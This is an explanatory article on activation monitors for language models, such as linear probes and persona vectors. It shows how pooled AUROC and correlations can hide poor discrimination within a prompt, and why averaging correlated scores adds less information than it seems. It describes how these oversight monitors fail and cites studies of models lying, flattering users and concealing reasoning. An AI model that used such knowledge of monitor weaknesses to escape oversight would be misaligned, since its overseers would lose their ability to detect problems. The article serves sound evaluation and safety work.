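# Activation monitors that detect problems in aggregate but not in single conversations

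## What an activation monitor measures and what "in aggregate" means

An activation monitor is any method that turns a language model's internal computations into a score for a problem in its behaviour, such as inventing facts, lying or taking on a hostile persona. Its main attraction is that it costs little to run, because it uses numbers the model has already computed. Having a second language model read and judge every conversation can double the cost of running the first. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind monitors that Google DeepMind has put into user-facing versions of Gemini, its language model, to catch people who want help with cyberattacks.

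Such scores often separate groups of conversations better than they separate good from bad replies within a group. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) show how large this difference can be. They wrote 275 system prompts, which are standing instructions that a deployer gives a model before a conversation starts. Each prompt told the model to play some role, and they combined each with 10 unrelated questions to make 2,750 short openings. From the model's first reply in each opening, they computed one score for how far the model had moved from its usual assistant character. Then they continued every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to run a ransomware attack, and had another model judge the replies.

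The score correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the share of an opening's 440 replies that were harmful. Openings in which the model stayed close to its assistant character very rarely led to harm. A deployer could use the score to help decide which roles to allow, but should be cautious, because "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant and the demon did more harm. The score can't be used to block only the harmful replies after a given opening, because all 440 replies share it. Taking a new reading from each reply might work better, though how much better depends on the problem and on how the monitor calculates its score.

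### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and these vectors are the model's activations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, so a 64-token reply produces about 6.4 million numbers. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, treat the activations as a block with three dimensions (layers, tokens and features) and compress nine layers of it into 896 numbers per reply. Many monitors use only one layer from somewhere in the middle.

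The model computes each token's activations from that token and everything before it, so activations in the middle of a reply also carry information about the system prompt and the user's question. A monitor that reads only the reply's activations therefore still has access to that information.

The most common monitor is a probe, a small classifier that someone trains on activations. The developer collects texts with labels (harmful or harmless, true or false), runs them through the model, saves the activations at the chosen layer, and fits a set of weights. In the simplest version the score of a text with $n$ tokens is

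$$s = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$, $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ is a constant. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss, $-[\,y\log\sigma(s) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(s))\,]$ summed over the examples, where $y$ is 1 for a bad text and 0 for a good one; confident mistakes cost the most. The monitor flags a text when $\sigma(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold on a separate set of examples, by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted most heavily.

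Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the score is high when the activations point along it. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested probes of this kind at OpenAI against asking the model directly whether a passage contains, for example, violence. Asking was a reasonable baseline, but probes could beat it by a wide margin given enough labelled examples. Poorly chosen examples can also produce a bad probe. Training rewards any direction that separates the two sets of text, so if the bad examples all came from one kind of prompt and the good ones from another, a direction that detects the kind of prompt will separate them even if it doesn't detect the problem.

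### Persona vectors

A persona vector needs no classifier. It is the average activation when a model shows a trait minus the average when it does not, and the method goes back to work by Chen and colleagues in 2025. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, applied it to seven traits. For each trait they used five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite. One of the prompts for sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user, begins "Agree with their opinions and tell them what they want to hear". Next they put the same 20 questions to the model under both sets of prompts and collected its replies. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged each reply on a scale of 0 to 100, and only replies that scored at least 50 both for showing the intended trait and for coherence stayed in. For each of those they averaged the activations over the tokens of the reply, giving one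 vector $h_i$ per reply, and took the difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{i \in D^+} h_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{i \in D^-} h_i$$

Here $D^+$ is the set of surviving replies that show the trait, and $D^-$ is the set that show its opposite. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism in much the same way, using 50 moral dilemmas with ten prefixes. But they kept a pair of replies only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50.

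To score a new text, one takes its activation vector $a$ at the same layer and computes the projection, which is the length of $a$ along the direction of $v$:

$$p = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In two dimensions, for example, $v = (3, 4)$ and $a = (2, 1)$ give a score of $(6 + 4)/5 = 2$. Sun and Zhang don't divide by $\lVert v \rVert$. For a single trait, this multiplies every score by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same.

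The judge looks at single replies, but the vector comes from comparing replies under one set of system prompts with replies under another. The procedure never compares a more sycophantic reply with a less sycophantic one from the same prompt. We might therefore expect projections to track system prompts well, and there is some evidence that they do. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a tool that shows people designing a chatbot which traits to expect from it. The tool reads the projection at the last token of the system prompt, before any conversation. To check it, Karny and colleagues had another model write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five levels of intensity, and fitted a straight line between level and projection. The fit was close for toxicity, empathy, formality, funniness and sociality ($R^2$ between 0.73 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect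 line), middling for sycophancy and encouragement, and poor for hallucination (0.34). This test compared projections with the intensity intended in the system prompts and did not measure how often the chatbot was toxic in practice. Karny and colleagues also noticed that shorter prompts with equivalent content got larger scores, so anyone using the scores has to watch for differences in prompt length.

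### How good a score is

A monitor's usefulness depends on what it flags, what it misses, and how rare the problem is. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gives a realistic base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Of 41,944 prompt-reply pairs, 1,535 (3.7%) had harmful replies. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the harmful replies and 5% of the harmless ones.

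| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 1,228 | 307 | 1,535 |
| Harmless replies | 2,020 | 38,389 | 40,409 |
| Total | 3,248 | 38,696 | 41,944 |

The detection rate is the share of harmful replies that the monitor flags, 1,228 of 1,535, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags, 2,020 of 40,409, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, 1,228 of 3,248, or 38%. Most flagged replies are therefore harmless, even though the monitor classifies most harmful and most harmless replies correctly. If one reply in a thousand were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 1.6%.

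All these figures change with the threshold, so researchers who want a single number that doesn't depend on it usually report the AUROC. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, which is how *PoolBench* (2026) defines it. If two bad replies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

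Values well below 0.5 mean that the monitor tends to score problem cases lower than harmless ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested an earlier lie-detection probe on honest replies and lies given under the same system prompt, which told the model to get facts wrong. The probe had been near perfect on other tests but fell to 0.171 on this one.

The AUROC has known defects as a guide to running an alarm, and it can go up while the alarm gets worse. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for AI agents, points out that the AUROC averages over all pairs, whereas an alarm depends on the few highest-scoring harmless cases. The AUROC also gives more weight to tasks that contribute more rows of data.

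### Which tokens, and at what moment

A monitor scores every token, and its designers have to decide how to turn those scores into one score for the whole text. They usually use the last token's score, the mean or the maximum. The mean dilutes high scores that occur on only a few tokens. If 20 tokens in a text of 2,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.05. The maximum is 5, but a single token that scores high by chance can also raise the maximum, and long texts have more of those tokens. Among other designs, Kramár and colleagues tested a compromise that averages the scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average.

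The best way to combine tokens differs between experiments. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared four methods for one detector over 20 domains and got a mean AUROC of 0.952 from the last token, 0.932 from the mean over the reply, 0.885 from the maximum and 0.853 from the mean over all tokens, including the prompt. Tillman and Mossing also found that averaging did substantially worse than the last token. But *Grounding Probes* (2026), which detects hallucinations from the activations of a second model as it reads a reply, found that the mean over the reply beat every individual token position at all 28 combinations of layer and model. The best method seems to depend on where in the text the evidence is, so a result for one method is weak evidence about another.

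When a monitor takes its reading matters more for the difference between groups and single replies. Some monitors read the prompt before the model writes anything. These include Karny and colleagues' chatbot tool and the Gemini probes in the published tests, which covered only user inputs. Others update a score as the model writes, so that a deployer can stop a reply partway, and still others wait until the reply is complete. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) took readings from both the prompt and the reply in the same texts, using vectors for traits such as dishonesty. It projected the last prompt token onto these vectors to capture the context, and the average over the reply to capture what the model wrote.

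What can a score mean if there is no reply yet? Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, have a clear answer. A model that answers the same question several times will be right on some tries and wrong on others, so before it answers there is only a probability of error:

$$p^*(x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is wrong}]$$

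where $x$ is the prompt and $a$ runs over the possible answers. They estimated this by sampling ten answers per prompt and trained the probe to predict the share of wrong ones. The probe is thus a monitor of prompts by design. It did surprisingly well. On SQuAD, a set of questions with short answers, the best reading before the answer trailed the best reading afterwards by between 0.5 and 10.8 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), depending on the model; on HotpotQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, the gap reached 13.9 points. These are comparisons across different questions, where it pays to know which questions are hard.

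When the prompt holds no clue, a monitor that reads activations before the reply begins does little better than chance, because the text it is judging does not exist yet. *Grounding Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.522 to 0.524 at the last prompt token.

### Two meanings of "in aggregate"

People who say that a monitor works "in aggregate" may mean one of two things. The first is that the monitor scores each reply, and bad replies tend to rank above good ones when replies to many different prompts are pooled. This is measured by the pooled AUROC, which Sharma and colleagues describe as standard practice in hallucination detection. They compare it with a within-question AUROC, called within-prompt AUROC from here on, which compares only replies to the same prompt. If a monitor gives every reply to a prompt the same score, as any monitor that reads only the prompt must, every comparison is a tie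 and its within-prompt AUROC is exactly 0.5, however high its pooled AUROC. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of a within-prompt part and a between-prompt part, and that the within-prompt part has zero weight when there is only one reply per prompt.

The effect can also be modest. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), one monitoring score for deception had an AUROC of 0.732 within two of the test conditions and 0.793 when replies from all conditions were pooled, including those where the instructions asked for falsehoods.

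The other meaning of "in aggregate" is that someone averages many scores into one. Lu and colleagues did this in a different part of their study, where they ran 100 conversations in each of four domains, averaged the activations across conversations at each turn, and projected the averages. Coding and writing conversations stayed near the assistant character, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI drifted away from it. These averages describe whole domains, so any one of the 100 therapy-like conversations may have drifted a lot or hardly at all.

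A monitor can succeed in one of these senses and fail in the other. Imagine a score that responds only to the topic of the question. It may have a high pooled AUROC with no averaging at all, and averaging it over a thousand replies to one question just returns the same number. Now imagine a score with a faint but real trace of whether each reply is honest. Its pooled AUROC might be 0.55, useless for blocking anything, and yet the average over a thousand independent replies could show that one model lies more than another, provided that the errors differ from reply to reply and so cancel. (Averaging over the tokens of one reply is "aggregate" in neither sense, since it still yields one score for one reply.)

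Both meanings depend on the unit, the thing that a verdict is about. It may be a reply, a conversation, a user, a system prompt or a whole model. For agents that carry out tasks with tools, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* lists the task, the request, the rollout (one attempt at a task) and the trajectory, and requires whoever sets up an alarm to say which of them it counts. Labels have units too, and it is easy to use labels for the wrong unit. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* compared labels for prompts with labels for the models' replies and found that they agreed on only 57% to 63% of 1,050 audited prompt-reply pairs, depending on who judged the pairs. In most of the disagreements, the prompt was malicious and the reply was safe. A monitor that detects malicious prompts without error could therefore still be poor at detecting harmful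 replies.

A high pooled AUROC leaves most of the practical questions open, including how much of it comes from differences between prompts and how much remains among replies to the same prompt. The answer may differ between hallucination, persona traits and deception. The score also doesn't show when averaging brings out a weak signal and when it only repeats the same mistake across many conversations. Someone who runs a monitor also has to know what threshold, if any, would let it stop a single conversation without too many false alarms, and whether it would be better to leave the reply alone and investigate the user, the system prompt or the model.

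## Why differences between prompts raise the pooled score

When an evaluation covers many prompts, almost all of the good-bad pairs used to compute a pooled AUROC contain replies to two different prompts. A monitor can therefore get a high pooled score just by recognising which prompts tend to produce bad replies.

### Splitting the pooled AUROC

Let prompt $i$ have $B_i$ bad replies and $G_i$ good ones, and let $B$ and $G$ be the totals over all prompts. For a bad reply $r$ and a good reply $r'$, let the credit $c(r, r')$ be 1 if the bad reply scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The pooled AUROC is the average credit over all $BG$ pairs, and the within-prompt AUROC is the average over the $W$ pairs that come from the same prompt:

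$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i \;\sum_{r \,\in\, \text{bad}_i}\;\sum_{r' \in\, \text{good}_i} c(r, r'), \qquad W = \sum_i B_i G_i$$

The between-prompt AUROC is the average credit over the other $BG - W$ pairs. Every pair falls into exactly one of the two sets, so

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}, \qquad w = \frac{W}{BG}$$

The identity holds for any set of scores, however they are grouped. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) used a version with two groups of patients to study clinical models. Sudjianto and Liu proved it for any number of groups in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025), a paper aimed at credit scoring and fraud detection.

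The weight $w$ is usually tiny. Suppose there are $N$ prompts with the same number of replies each, and a share $p_i$ of the replies to prompt $i$ is bad. Then the number of replies cancels out, and

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average bad rate. The second fraction equals 1 only when all prompts have the same bad rate, and it shrinks as the prompts become more different. With 100 prompts, at most 1% of the pairs compare replies to the same prompt, and sampling more replies per prompt doesn't raise that limit.

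Here is an example with 100 prompts and 10 replies per prompt. Each of the 50 risky prompts has nine bad replies and one good one, and each of the 50 safe prompts has one bad reply and nine good ones. That makes 500 bad replies and 500 good ones, which form 250,000 pairs of a bad and a good reply. The monitor scores every reply by the share of its prompt's replies that are bad, which is 0.9 for the risky prompts and 0.1 for the safe ones.

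| Bad reply from | Good reply from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky prompt | Safe prompt | 450 × 450 = 202,500 | Bad reply scores higher | 202,500 |
| Risky prompt | Risky prompt | 450 × 50 = 22,500 | Tie | 11,250 |
| Safe prompt | Safe prompt | 50 × 450 = 22,500 | Tie | 11,250 |
| Safe prompt | Risky prompt | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | Bad reply scores lower | 0 |
| Total | | 250,000 | | 225,000 |

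The pooled AUROC is 225,000/250,000, or 0.90. Each prompt has 9 × 1 = 9 same-prompt pairs, for a total of 900, so $w$ is 900/250,000, or 0.36%. All 900 are ties, so the within-prompt AUROC is 0.50. The remaining 249,100 pairs contribute 224,550 to the numerator, so the between-prompt AUROC is 224,550/249,100, or 0.901. The weighted average of the two is 0.0036 × 0.50 + 0.9964 × 0.901 = 0.90, which matches the pooled AUROC.

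If we subtract 0.01 from the score of every bad reply, the monitor ranks every same-prompt pair the wrong way round. Its within-prompt AUROC is then 0, but its pooled AUROC is still 0.81. If we add 0.01 instead, the within-prompt AUROC is 1 and the pooled AUROC is 0.99. Almost all of that gain comes from pairs of replies to different prompts, because the extra 0.01 also breaks ties between replies to different risky prompts and between replies to different safe prompts. The between-prompt AUROC therefore depends on how well a monitor judges replies as well as how well it recognises risky prompts.

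Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured all of these quantities on real replies. They scored each reply by the model's certainty, which they computed from output probabilities rather than activations, but the arithmetic is the same. The score was the gap in log-probability between the most likely and twentieth most likely next tokens, averaged over the reply. Five models answered questions from two mathematics contests and a science test, 512 times per question. On average, 99.05% of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect reply came from different questions. The correct reply scored higher in 80.1% of the different-question pairs and 58.3% of the same-question pairs, and the pooled AUROC was 0.799. For one model, Gemma4-26B, the same-question figure was 0.498, no better than chance, while the pooled figure was 0.763.

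### The same split for correlations

When a judge rates replies for a trait on a scale of 0 to 100, there are no good and bad replies to pair up, and the natural summary is the correlation between scores and ratings. Differences between prompts raise this as well. For a score $X$, a rating $Y$ and a system prompt $Z$, the law of total covariance states that

$$\operatorname{cov}(X,Y) = \operatorname{E}\!\big[\operatorname{cov}(X,Y \mid Z)\big] + \operatorname{cov}\!\big(\operatorname{E}[X \mid Z],\, \operatorname{E}[Y \mid Z]\big)$$

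The first term is the average covariance among replies to the same system prompt. The second is the covariance across prompts of each prompt's averages. Variances split the same way.

Suppose a researcher collects equally many replies under three system prompts, one that discourages a trait, one that leaves it alone and one that encourages it. The mean scores are 0, 5 and 10 respectively, and the mean ratings are 20, 50 and 80. Under each prompt, the standard deviation is 2 for scores and 20 for ratings, and scores are unrelated to ratings.

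- The covariance of the averages is $[(-5)(-30) + 0 + (5)(30)]/3 = 100$, and the covariance within prompts is 0, so the total is 100.
- The variance of the scores is $50/3$ between prompts plus $2^2$ within them, or 20.67.
- The variance of the ratings is $1800/3$ between prompts plus $20^2$ within them, or 1,000.

The pooled correlation is $100/\sqrt{20.67 \times 1000}$, or about 0.70, even though the monitor cannot help decide which of two replies to the same prompt shows more of the trait. Most readers would take a correlation that high as good evidence that the monitor measures the trait in a reply.

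The pooled correlation also depends heavily on which system prompts the researcher chose. With milder prompts, giving mean scores of 4, 5 and 6 and mean ratings of 44, 50 and 56, the averages would fall on the same straight line, but the pooled correlation would be 0.09. Persona vectors are especially prone to this problem because researchers often test them on prompts written to bring out or suppress a trait.

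### Ecological correlation and Simpson's paradox

Sociologists ran into the same difficulty. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson (1950) objected to the common practice of using correlations between area averages to draw conclusions about individuals. In the 1930 US census, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals. The correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across nine larger regions. Being foreign-born correlated positively with illiteracy across individuals (0.118), but the percentage of foreign-born residents correlated negatively with the percentage of illiterate residents across states (−0.526).

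Robinson called a correlation of group averages an ecological correlation and gave an equation that links it to the others. Rearranged, it is the law of total covariance divided by the standard deviations:

$$r = \eta_X\,\eta_Y\, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w$$

Here $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, $r_e$ is the ecological correlation, and $r_w$ is the correlation within groups. $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the shares of the variance of $X$ and $Y$ that lie between groups. In the example with three system prompts, these shares are 0.81 and 0.60. There $r_e$ is 1 because the averages lie on a straight line, and $r_w$ is 0. The equation again gives $\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.60}$, or 0.70.

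In that small data set, the correlation is 1 when the replies to each system prompt are averaged, 0.70 across all individual replies, and 0 among the replies to any single prompt. Charts of averages tend to look convincing because averaging removes the variation within each group.

In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. If the correlation within each of the three system prompts were −0.5, replies with more of the trait would tend to score lower under every prompt, yet the pooled correlation would be +0.56. The AUROC example showed the same reversal when the bad replies' scores were lowered by 0.01, with an AUROC of 0 within prompts and 0.81 overall.

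Robinson's warning and Simpson's paradox are easy to confuse because both involve groups. Robinson warned against replacing individuals with group averages, which can mislead even if nothing reverses. Simpson's paradox occurs in individual-level data when the analysis ignores which group each individual belongs to. A pooled AUROC uses individual replies, so it is not strictly an ecological correlation, but it does carry the risk of Simpson's paradox. A full reversal is the extreme case. A monitor with a pooled score of 0.90 and a within-prompt score of 0.50 shows no reversal, yet it is useless for choosing among replies to one prompt.

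### Choosing among prompts and choosing among replies

The pooled score is still the right measure when the choice is among replies to different prompts and the test has the same mix of prompts as real traffic. A reviewer with time to read 100 of yesterday's replies wants the worst ones, whether they rank high because of the prompt or the reply. Ordinary traffic is often like this, since most prompts get a single reply. In the example with 100 prompts, flagging every score above 0.5 catches 450 of the 500 bad replies and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 good ones. That makes the monitor a decent filter, even though it could have made every decision from the prompt alone.

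A deployer who is choosing among prompts, for instance to decide which questions to send to a stronger model, needs one judgment per prompt. Zhou and colleagues' cross-question C-index is a measure for this use. It is the probability that, of two questions the model answers correctly at different rates, the one with the higher rate also has the higher average certainty.

The pooled figure misleads when someone has to choose among replies to one prompt. Suppose the deployer blocks a flagged reply and has the model try again. In the example, every new reply to a risky prompt also scores 0.9 and is blocked, so the user never gets an answer, even though one in ten of those replies is good. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of prompts. If the deployer withdraws the 50 risky prompts, all the remaining replies score 0.1, and the pooled AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.50 with no change to the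 monitor.

Medical statisticians make the same distinction. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) used data from 2,081 patients in 35 hospitals to study a model that predicts death after brain injury. They argue that doctors decide whom to treat within their own hospital, so the model should be judged by how well it ranks patients in the same hospital.

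There is also evidence that choosing the wrong measure leads people to the wrong method. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question several times, then took a vote weighted by the model's confidence in each answer. They compared four ways of measuring confidence. A yes-or-no statement of confidence by the model was the best calibrated, meaning that stated confidence most closely matched the share of correct answers, but it was the least useful for voting. It put the correct answer above the incorrect one in only 52.2% of same-question pairs. The most useful method for voting used the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. It was less well calibrated but reached 62.3%, and ten votes weighted this way did as well as 18.6 unweighted ones. Ranking the four methods by how well they separated correct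 from incorrect answers to the same question gave the same order as ranking them by usefulness for voting. Four methods is a small sample, but the result has a clear explanation, since confidence that is the same for every answer to a question can't change the vote.

Zhou and colleagues then used certainty for both kinds of decision. Certainty early in a reply helped them decide how many replies to sample for each question, and they weighted the votes by certainty near the end. Together, these steps raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% and cut the number of generated tokens by 82.4%. Adjusting the number of replies per question produced the reduction in tokens. With the same reduced samples but unweighted votes, accuracy was 78.44%, so weighting the votes added about one percentage point.

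### Prompts with only good or only bad replies

The within-prompt AUROC excludes prompts whose replies are all good or all bad, because they have no pairs of a good and a bad reply to compare. These prompts still count in the pooled and between-prompt figures, which complicates the comparison because they tend to be easy to rank, given their extreme bad rates.

If we add 100 prompts to the earlier example, 50 with ten bad replies each and 50 with ten good ones each, and the monitor again gives each reply its prompt's bad rate, the pooled AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.975. The within-prompt AUROC stays at 0.50 because it still describes only the original 100 prompts. Some of the gap between a pooled and a within-prompt figure may therefore come from the choice of prompts rather than a difference in how hard the two tasks are for the monitor.

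Zhou and colleagues checked how much this mattered. Of their 1,290 combinations of model and question, 865 had both correct and incorrect replies, and the within-question AUROC of 0.615 covers only those. The C-index was 0.740 on the full set and 0.666 on the 865, so using the same combinations for both measures shrank the gap from 0.125 to 0.051 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.112). More than half of the original gap therefore came from combinations that the AUROC excluded. The remaining gap could be zero for this certainty score, but a gap clearly remained for two of the other three scores they tried.

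Rare problems make the shortage of mixed prompts worse. If 1% of the replies to a prompt are bad and a researcher samples ten, the chance of getting at least one of each kind is only 9.6%. Sampling more replies raises that chance but leaves $w$ just as small. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758 across questions. In 73 pairs of answers to the same question, it ranked the correct one higher 74% of the time, so much of the signal seems to remain within questions. On school mathematics problems, where the model was right about 95% of the time, the same test was too imprecise to show an effect or rule one out.

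### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should report the pooled, between-prompt and within-prompt figures together, along with the number of prompts and same-prompt pairs used for the within-prompt figure. It should also report the between-prompt figure for the mixed prompts alone, so that it can be compared fairly with the within-prompt figure. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests how well AI agents judge their own progress on physical tasks, does part of this. It reports that the agents' confidence had a pooled AUROC above chance for all eight models, but that Gemini's AUROC within single attempts at a task was close to chance on some judgments.

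The report should state how it weights the prompts. The formula above counts every pair equally, which gives the most weight to prompts with an even mix of good and bad replies. Another method is to compute an AUROC for each prompt and take the plain average. For Gemma4-26B, Zhou and colleagues got 0.498 by the first method and 0.568 by the second, from the same replies. In the hospital study, changing the weights moved the within-hospital summary from 0.75 to 0.84, while the overall figure was 0.80. Van Klaveren and colleagues, who ran that study, recommend a method that also estimates how much the true value varies between hospitals. The formula for the split holds only when every pair counts equally.

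When a monitor is trained, all replies to the same prompt should be kept together, in either the training set or the test set. Sharma and colleagues calculated that with ten replies per question and a random 75% of replies used for training, a question has a 94% chance of appearing in both sets. The monitor can then learn which questions tend to get wrong answers and recognise them in the test. For an earlier hallucination detector called HARP, splitting replies at random raised the pooled AUROC on one set of questions from 67.7% to 81.0%. The training and test sets are nearly the same size either way, so readers can't spot the problem from the results.

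Finally, the intervals around each figure should come from resampling prompts, as in Kirin and in Zhou et al. The procedure draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the replies to each one, recomputes every figure, and repeats this many times. If a prompt appears twice in one resample, its copies must still count as the same prompt, or same-prompt pairs will be counted in the between-prompt figure.

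Resampling single replies treats them as independent, which can make a confidence interval far too narrow. Suppose the researcher with three system prompts had collected 1,000 replies under each. A standard 95% interval for the pooled correlation of 0.70 would run from about 0.68 to 0.71. But leaving out the middle prompt would change the correlation to 0.77, and leaving out either of the others would change it to 0.47. With only three prompts, the data can't show what the correlation would be on a new set of prompts, however many replies there are.

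## What averaging many scores can and cannot reveal

Averaging a monitor's scores over a unit's many replies keeps what those replies have in common and removes most of what varies between them. The averages work well for comparing units if the problem is the only thing the replies have in common, which is seldom true of ordinary traffic.

### How an average separates two kinds of unit

Write the score of reply $j$ from unit $u$ as

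$$s_{uj} = \theta_u + c_{uj} + \varepsilon_{uj}$$

Here $\theta_u$ is the unit's true level, $c_{uj}$ is the effect of the prompt's content, and $\varepsilon_{uj}$ is the noise across repeated answers by the same unit to the same prompt. For example, a question about overdoses may raise the score whichever model answers it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits test scores in nearly the same way, into an average for each question and noise around it.

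Now suppose there are good units with a true level of 0 and bad units with a true level of $\delta$, and that single scores from either kind follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If we draw one reply from a bad unit and one from a good unit, the difference between their scores has mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The chance that the bad unit's reply scores higher is

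$$\text{AUROC}_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a $\delta$ of about $0.36\,\sigma$, a small shift that the spread of single scores almost hides.

Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the number inside $\Phi$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. With 50 replies per unit, that number rises from 0.253 to 1.79, and the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.96. The 0.96 is the chance that a bad unit has a higher average score than a good one. The monitor is no better than before at judging individual replies.

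### Correlated scores and effective sample size

That calculation assumed independent errors. In practice, a unit's replies resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with the problem. A chatbot for pharmacists gets thousands of questions about doses, and if the monitor reacts to talk of drugs, all the chatbot's scores will be too high by a similar amount, which averaging can't remove.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two scores from the same unit, among units of the same kind, so that the real difference between good and bad units doesn't count towards it. The variance of the mean then combines $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

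$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s_u) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

This is the variance we would get from a smaller number of independent scores, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, a term that the UN Statistics Division credits to Kish in 1965. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it. With $\rho = 0.1$, 50 replies are equivalent to 8.5 independent ones, and the AUROC is 0.77 instead of the 0.96 that 50 independent replies would give. A million replies are equivalent to 10 independent ones, and the AUROC is 0.79.

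| Replies per unit | AUROC, $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.01$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Correlations that look negligible can matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many correlated observations give the same information as $n_0$ independent ones. The answer is $n_0(1-\rho)/(1-n_0\rho)$. Matching 50 independent replies takes 99 correlated replies when $\rho$ is 0.01. When $\rho$ is 0.02, the denominator is zero, so no number of correlated replies is enough.

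Measured correlations vary widely. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, collected 8,830 replies to 350 prompts from eight model variants under three conditions. Replies to the same prompt correlated at 0.171, so the full set carries about as much information as 1,716 independent replies, and the audit's confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models judge the same answers ten times each. On the balanced half of their benchmark, the correlations ran from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments from the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

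Other data show hardly any clustering. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no clustering by prompt in votes from Arena, where people choose between two models' replies and few prompts recur. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) measured the correlation between labels on successive utterances in human conversations. It was 0.03 for whether an utterance was emotional and about −0.35 for whether it was a question, since people rarely ask two questions in a row. None of these figures comes from activation scores, so a deployer has to measure $\rho$ for the monitor in use. They can do this by scoring many units known to be harmless and estimating how much of the variance in scores lies between units.

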